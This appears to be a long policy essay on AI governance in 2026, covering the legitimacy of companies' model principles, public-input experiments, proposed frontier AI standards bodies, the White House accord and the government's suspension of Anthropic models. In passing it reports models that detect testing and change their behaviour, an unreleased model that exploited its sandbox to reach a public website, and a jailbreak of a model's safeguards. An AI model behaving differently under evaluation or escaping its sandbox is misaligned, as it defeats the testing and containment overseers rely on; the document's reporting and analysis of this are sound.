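Giving reviewers more access may not be enough either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a reviewer could see everything the company has and still reach the wrong conclusion.

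### Whether good behaviour makes a model legitimate

AI companies govern users partly by contract, through usage policies that forbid activities such as running scams or building weapons. They also shape their models during training with principles that affect people who may never have seen them. In the method Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a model drafts an answer, critiques it against a written principle and revises it. A model then uses such principles to choose the better of two answers, and training rewards answers like the ones chosen. If the principles favour caution about medical advice, millions of people will get cautious answers.

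Abiri argues that a model can behave well and still lack perceived legitimacy. Alignment engineers try to make a system pursue the right objectives safely, but people also ask what right someone had to choose those objectives. Abiri's example is social media, which gave people far more access to information and larger audiences, but the public came to question why a handful of companies should set the terms of online speech.

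Abiri proposes three principles for regulators:

- *Integration* means making important rules for AI in institutions that people already accept as rule-makers, such as a legislature, an agency or an industry code under public supervision. A public body could, for instance, adopt the principles for a model and publish its reasons. Engineers would then train the model on them, and auditors could compare its behaviour with the text.
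- *Familiarity* means explaining the rules in forms that people in a particular country know how to use. A company might publish a rulebook in plain language, keep its categories stable and log every change.
- *Contestation* means giving people a real second look at decisions that affect them, with a deadline, an impartial reviewer and a remedy. The company must not control which cases the reviewer can hear.

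Some of the evidence for this approach comes from a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which Abiri cites. In the study, legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see policies as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. These results support the claim that visible rules increase acceptance, but they also show that people may accept rules that are wrong by many moral standards. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which a company displays procedures that change little.

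Nobody has tested whether the three principles would make people more willing to accept an AI company's rules. Integration is especially difficult for a model that people use worldwide, because a user in India has little reason to recognise a rule that Californians adopted. Abiri suggests a general set of rules with local additions. That might work among democracies, but an authoritarian government could use its local addition to make a model repeat official doctrine.

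### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let about 1,000 Americans help write a constitution for a model. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Staff removed duplicates, selected the proposals with broad support and rewrote them as principles for training. About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people.

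The researchers then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. So public input didn't make the model worse, at least at that size. But the participants were all American, and staff made many choices after the votes and before the training. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its own staff mostly wrote.

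In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tried methods such as video discussions between strangers and software to find statements that opposing groups can both support. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding. In 2025 it compared its written rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries and changed some of the rules, though it chose which suggestions to accept.

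In Erman and Furendal's terms, both companies acted as an "agent of democracy" but not as a "democratic agent". The participants gave advice, and neither company had to consult them again.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta went further with its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. The Board's members include lawyers, academics and journalists from outside the company. They are paid by a trust, which Meta initially funded with $130 million, so that the company can't stop a member's salary after an unwelcome decision. Users who lose an appeal to Meta over a post can ask the Board to review the case. The Board chooses a few cases and publishes the reasons for its decisions. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject wider recommendations as long as it responds to them.

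A Cambodian case from 2023 shows the difference. The prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta had left it up. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

The Board hears few of the appeals that users submit. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million and published 12 full decisions, roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in nine of the 12, but these cases don't represent Meta's overall error rate because the Board picks difficult and important ones. Its decisions are useful mainly when Meta applies the reasoning to similar posts.

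The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it said the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Meta can also still change its policies. In January 2025 it announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily, but couldn't reverse the changes. In Abiri's view, court-like procedures can help justify how a company moderates speech, but they don't justify its having so much power over speech.

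An AI company could set up a similar board for customers whose accounts it closes. Appeals against a model's answers would be harder to organise, because users often can't tell which rule produced a refusal, and the model may answer differently the next time.

| Device | Who takes part | Reasons | Appeal | Power to overrule | What the company can still do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | Specialists | Published, but Anthropic can redact evidence | None | None | End METR's access |
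| Anthropic's public constitution | About 1,000 Americans | Published results | None | None | Ignore the results |
| OpenAI's grants | People in ten projects | Published reports | None | None | Ignore the results |
| Oversight Board | Outside experts, with public comments | Published decisions | Yes, in very few cases | Over individual posts | Change the policies behind its decisions |

### The case for acting before there is a law

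No law required a framework when Anthropic published its first one, and waiting for legislation would have meant releasing models without those commitments. The company called its strategy a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices and governments later turn them into law. Some of this has happened. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU now expect the largest developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic also says its own policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

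Amodei defended the strategy in October 2026 after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed ways in which Anthropic had fallen short. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei accepted that the company had made mistakes, but pointed to sacrifices it had made, such as adopting strict biological safeguards and supporting California's advanced AI law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. He also argued that a company has far more influence over its rivals if it is at the frontier.

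That last claim weakens the case somewhat, because a company that must stay at the frontier to do good has a reason to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic gave the same competitive pressure as its reason for no longer promising to pause. The absence of a law also justifies taking precautions much better than it justifies choosing a model's values without the public. A company can block help with biological weapons while it waits for a legislature, since hardly anyone disputes that rule. It has a weaker claim to settle how a model should discuss abortion or religion, though it has to choose something in the meantime. Anthropic itself writes in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

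Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework and can revise it. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than its better-known policy. Calvin complained that this document is weaker and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility.

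## The plan for an industry standards body for frontier AI

California lets each AI company write the safety framework it has to follow. A shared standards body would hold them all to the same requirements, and several heads of AI companies asked for one in 2026, just after experiencing less predictable regulation. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release its next model only to partners the government had vetted.

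### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to set up a federally overseen body like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards.

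Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The requirement would apply to foreign models and to open ones, which anyone can download. Less capable models would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

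AI companies would probably provide most of the money, because the tests need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Axios reports that Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. The companies would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

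Rivals were unusually polite about the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a public agency like the FAA, with the power to block unsafe models. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that all three laboratory heads agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release.

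A test shortly before release can come too late, however. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to have no access to the wider internet. During internal testing, it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox so that it could post a result on a public website. A standards body that first saw the model a month before launch could not have prevented this.

### The White House draft

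Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The story, which also ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would use and what the SEC would do.

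The White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In a Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes this to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

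### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with its rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

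Nearly everything else known about the plan comes from unnamed sources. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to 李, the planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Specifying this could remove some of the ambiguity that made Anthropic's old thresholds hard to apply.

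The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. A centre in the Commerce Department already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that the centre had enough resources. Membership was also undecided. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan adds that nobody had specified the authority's enforcement powers. The companies based their plan on FINRA, which suggests that they would pay for the authority themselves, but neither account describes its funding.

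People under discussion for chief executive and chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would advise on standards for a company he has a duty towards.

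### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord at the White House. It contains four voluntary steps. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes three of them:

- Each company adopts "robust internal controls".
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
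- A committee of the company's board reviews reports from internal and external auditors.

The remaining step appears to be an internal team to monitor model safety, which the companies included when they later set dates for their commitments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the steps lets one company check another, since each hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. The accord's text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

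Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The group began work later that month and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance. The commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

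The order of these dates is odd. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against, and the board committee may review compliance on the day those standards are due. The standards are also internal, so two companies could each pass an audit while following quite different rules.

The accord does cover one danger that Hassabis's release test could miss. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company that applied such controls during development might catch a model like the one that escaped from OpenAI's enclosure.

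### How the plans compare with earlier self-regulators

The earlier self-regulators that could discipline their members had most of the features in this table. FINRA has all five.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, by law | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Undecided | No |
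| Supervising agency | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | None | SI Force agrees dates with the companies |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | Tests before release | Certified auditors; its own testing role is undecided | An auditor that each company hires |
| Sanctions | Fines and expulsion | None at first, then exclusion from the US market | Not set out | None |
| Outsiders on the board | More public than industry members | Majority independent | Undecided | No shared board |

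Compulsory membership matters because careful companies can lose customers to careless ones. Suppose a 30-day wait for testing costs a company $300 million, mostly because customers go to a rival that didn't wait. If defying the standards body would cost it only $50 million in lost reputation, the company will skip the test. But if every rival has to wait too, the delay might cost only $40 million, and the same $50 million penalty is enough. If the body leaves out Meta and the makers of open models, its members could still lose customers to them, so the penalty would again be too small.

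The accord has a broader membership than the reported plan for the Standards Authority, since Zuckerberg and Huang signed it after opposing a new regulator. They probably signed because it commits them to less. The Forest Stewardship Council faced the same choice between strict rules and more members.

Frontier AI companies are few, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all, so they share some of the common fate that made the nuclear industry's self-regulator effective. But Nasdaq dealers showed that members of a self-regulator may protect a practice that benefits them all. AI companies have good reason to want their rivals to guard against theft and terrorism, but less reason to want a strict rule on using unreleased models to speed up their own research, because they all gain from doing so.

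Even a body with all five features can be lenient. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement at FINRA who thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". A consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, but FINRA applied it to none of them in the first year.

Congress could make membership of an AI body compulsory, but members might then raise the constitutional objections that FINRA faces in court. The Standards Authority would avoid most of those objections by staying private, but it would have little power over a company that ignored it. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also lead to an antitrust case unless the government had authorised it.

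It is not clear which agency could supervise such a body convincingly. The Commerce Department's testing centre has technical staff, but its director resigned in July after about three months. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### Five problems in the design

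In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but identify five problems its designers must solve. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the US standards agency.

**Independence.** Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and many risky bonds got excellent ratings. AI companies that pay their own evaluators would create a similar conflict. If an auditor's only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, and it lost one of them over a harsh report, its income would fall by about 17 per cent. A majority of public members on the board helps, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that those members can also develop conflicts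 of interest over time.

**National security.** Unlike FINRA, an AI body might find that a model can design a weapon. Foreign spies would want both that finding and the body's access to unreleased models. Heavy secrecy could turn the body into a branch of the intelligence services without their usual protections. But if it avoided dangerous subjects, the United States might learn from an adversary what the models can do. The problem is already practical, since the task force and the companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography at their December meeting. The government said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

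Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* adds that China has no obvious reason to listen to it. At home, people who worry about jobs, privacy and inequality may distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. Good tests for biological weapons would not answer this objection, which resembles Erman and Furendal's objection to taking the agenda as given.

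**Access and talent.** Evaluators now see a model only if its developer lets them, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. People who know how to test these models are also scarce, and many work for the companies, so it is hard to find an expert whom everyone trusts. The Trump administration dropped its first choice to lead the Commerce Department's centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics attack outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research.

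**Measurement.** The science of testing frontier models is not settled. Benchmarks stop being informative once every model does well on them, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. Test results are also less certain than they look. A model that behaves dangerously 1 per cent of the time would still pass 300 independent trials without a failure about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it did a million tasks a day, it would behave dangerously in about 10,000 of them.

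To deal with the conflict over money, Nguyen and colleagues would separate three functions from the start, each with its own organisation and finances. One group would write the specifications defining "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. The companies could pay for shared testing tools that all evaluators could use, through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be run and funded separately from both.

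The proposal looks affordable. Writing specifications mainly requires salaries, while large-scale testing requires expensive computing power, so a government or a group of charities could plausibly pay for the specifications without paying for the tests. On the EU's standards committee, employees of AI companies help write the rules their employers will follow. The proposal would have prevented this only if it restricted who writes the standards as well as who pays for them. It also doesn't solve the access problem, since a well-funded evaluator still needs a right to see the model.

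### Whether industry should start without the government

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the best case for keeping the government at a distance. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could dismiss the head of any new AI agency. Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Gadinis thinks companies already have many of the right internal procedures, but no independent party checks whether they are followed. He wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to check that companies comply with it.

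His precedent is international accounting. The profession set up a committee in 1973 to write standards and controlled it for a quarter of a century. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its members worked full time, cut their ties to their firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. Public regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say in the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

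The accounting precedent is good evidence against the view that private standards must favour whoever pays for them. But by Gadinis's own account, the club reformed because the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it did, and the standards became compulsory because governments adopted them. Accounting also shows that standards and outside review don't guarantee a sound audit, since Enron's auditor had both, including a clean review from another firm. A private AI body would need some public authority that could withhold something valuable from it, and no public authority has that power over the Standards Authority as reported.

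Several critics think voluntary arrangements are not enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, stresses that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern without solving the problem.

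Hassabis can reply that his proposal was always meant to become compulsory, and that a voluntary trial lets testers find out which tests work before the law depends on them. That is sensible in a field with so few settled ways of measuring things. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical argument but wants independent audits and a clear and precise plan for moving to mandatory rules. Hassabis sets no date. He would make the tests compulsory once they are "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that. If the companies had a say, they could postpone the binding rules by finding fault with the tests.

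Other critics fear that the authority would do too much. A body run by the largest companies could set requirements that smaller rivals can't afford, like the expensive fire test in the battery example. 李 reports that open developers might also find it difficult to take part in writing the standards. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most start-ups and universities, and he would give open-source representatives seats on the board. But those protections depend on where the body sets its benchmarks and whether it moves them as models improve.

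Exempting capable open models also has a drawback. A company that discovers a flaw in a model it runs on its own computers can change or withdraw the model, but a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Nguyen's *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that businesses are exploring open models, mostly Chinese, for important decisions regardless of how carefully the American companies proceed.

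Nguyen wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory body with the power to certify evaluators and enforce standards. He would also have AI companies fund evaluators through an independent non-profit, instead of paying them directly and then hiring their staff. A statute could make membership compulsory and let the body impose sanctions, powers that three companies can't give themselves. It could also guarantee evaluators access to models that a company would prefer not to show them.

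## Government control of AI models and whom the public trusts with it

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market by sending their maker a letter, without holding a hearing, publishing a rule or giving the public a reason.

### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had set out a gentler approach in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He was responding to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other partners,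 and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. All of these steps are voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing.

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

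Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. The government published no findings, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

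Two weeks later Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but began with a few partners at the government's request. It did not receive clearance for a wide release until July.

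The White House finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it withheld all 30 further records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

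### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, and makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a government request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of Conner's, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

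Even an uncertain threat can have this effect. Suppose a 30-day review would cost a company $200 million in delayed sales, and a shutdown of its model for several weeks would cost $2 billion. The company will volunteer for the review if it thinks skipping it raises the chance of a shutdown by more than 10 percentage points. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, encouraged companies to make this calculation. He told a House committee in July that they now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path, according to S&P Global (2026).

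The arrangement is worse for companies than licensing in one respect, because a company with a licence knows that it may sell its product. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and the government still forced it to withdraw the model.

Licensing can be legitimate, as it is for medicines and aircraft. The legitimacy of this version depends on its legal basis, its criteria, the reasons officials give and the chance to appeal.

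| | Voluntary framework | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | The order names no statute that authorises the review | An export-control law, which may not cover access to a model |
| Published criteria | None; the tests are classified and the text is secret | None |
| Reasons | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | No specific details |
| Appeal | The order creates no rights that a court can enforce | No clear route except negotiation or a lawsuit |

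The statutory question is the hardest. Commerce regularly sends confidential letters telling chip companies that they need a licence to supply particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said that this power was not new but that the breadth of this order was unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. One regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China.

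The letter also depended on treating the use of a model as an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable sees only an answer, not the weights or code. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can collect millions of answers and train a rival model on them. But giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though an engineer could work out some of the source code from it.

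Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and thought the legal authority plausible. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. Such challenges are difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to get a court to examine an agency's reasons.

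The framework handles appeals worse than the letter does. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers can do little to dispute a finding that their model is covered, since the record is classified and the order defines no standard. The order also sets no deadline for the government's answer. Another article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without a statute. If that is right, calling the scheme "voluntary" lets the government avoid asking Congress for the power to compel companies, while companies behave as though it already had that power.

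### The case for speed and secrecy

An American agency that follows normal procedure can take a year or more to make a rule. If criminals can use a new model to break into hospital computer systems, the government can't wait that long. It also can't describe a jailbreak in public without helping attackers use it. Publishing the classified tests would let developers train their models to pass them, and would reveal to foreign governments which abilities worry American officials.

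The administration also defended its conduct in June. Kessler said that this type of letter didn't require sign-off from other departments, and that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A Commerce spokesman described the two weeks of talks as quick and said they protected security and American leadership in AI. The light approach also has some outside support. A scholar quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* preferred the order to proposals that would require licences for frontier AI, but wanted limits on the review.

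These are good reasons to act before explaining and to keep the tests secret, but much weaker reasons to hide who must take the tests, how long an answer takes or how a company can ask for a second review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Judges can also examine classified evidence in private.

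Secrecy may even make the government less well informed. The Center for Data Innovation observes that Anthropic and the government settled the dispute through private letters, leaving no standard for the next company. Companies may share less if they risk losing their models by being open about weaknesses. Mining companies in New South Wales shared less when they stopped trusting their inspectors.

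Voters also can't judge rules they haven't seen. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts defended presidential control because it tells voters whom to blame, but here they don't know what they would be blaming the administration for. Some people suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" in February. There is no public proof of retaliation, but the administration can't easily disprove it while it won't publish its reasons.

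### What Congress could write instead

Several proposals would let the government withdraw a dangerous model but make it justify doing so.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must have | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | The export-control bureau | A written finding from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | One body assesses and another enforces |
| War on the Rocks | A new agency that Congress creates | An independently confirmed finding, with the burden of proof on the government | Courts; restrictions lapse if the agency misses its deadlines |
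| Center for American Progress | The president, temporarily | Reasons the government must disclose | Courts, and perhaps a vote in Congress |

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes the smallest change. The testing centre already evaluates models but has no power to restrict them. The export-control bureau has that power, but evaluation isn't its main job. Requiring a written finding would connect the two. But both belong to the same department, so a president who wanted a particular finding could pressure the people who write it. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with the centre if doing so can lead to enforcement.

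The agency proposed in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, would give companies more protection. Its restrictions would expire unless officials proved their case, so delay would hurt the government rather than the company. But the agency would need enough experts to meet demanding deadlines, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its head at will.

Bills in Congress address parts of the problem, and Conner describes two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. According to Tech Policy Press, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, while the AI Incident Reporting Act would make Commerce tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Audits and reports would give officials better evidence, but they would not by themselves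 prevent a repeat of June's events, because the president could still use export controls. Conner therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever legal power the government uses, which seems essential to any of these plans.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more government power over AI five months after the government had used its power against his company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

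This would control models earlier than the June order does, perhaps early enough to prevent an escape during internal tests. It would also be much more intrusive because officials would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Those conditions matter even more for decisions about training.

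Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Stigler's theory makes the suspicion understandable, since compulsory assessments could burden smaller rivals, as the fire test did in the battery example. But the waiting period would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, Sacks would also need to show that the industry had moved policy away from the public interest, and the proposal can't have done that because Congress hasn't adopted it. His charge makes more sense as a warning about the details, such as how large a company must be before the rules apply and who chooses the evaluators.

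### Authority over people in other countries

Commerce's letter gave no warning before cutting off customers around the world, who had no vote in American elections. On Black's account, a regulator needs the acceptance of communities like these customers, although the United States can evidently act without it.

Allied regulators may also lose the chance to test American models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but Conner says it is unclear whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, other countries would have to rely on American tests they can't see, much as foreign aviation regulators once relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX.

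Governments have begun to look for agreement on AI. In September, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

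Statements of this kind don't normally bind anyone, but a government can cite them when it asks a company for information. Rival powers might accept a duty to disclose incidents because it is modest. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the countries that make the leading models, but it would need the consent of governments that disagree on most other issues. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee asked for a law in September. This order is risky for Britain because its regulators will gain no new powers while the talks continue.

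### Whom people trust with AI

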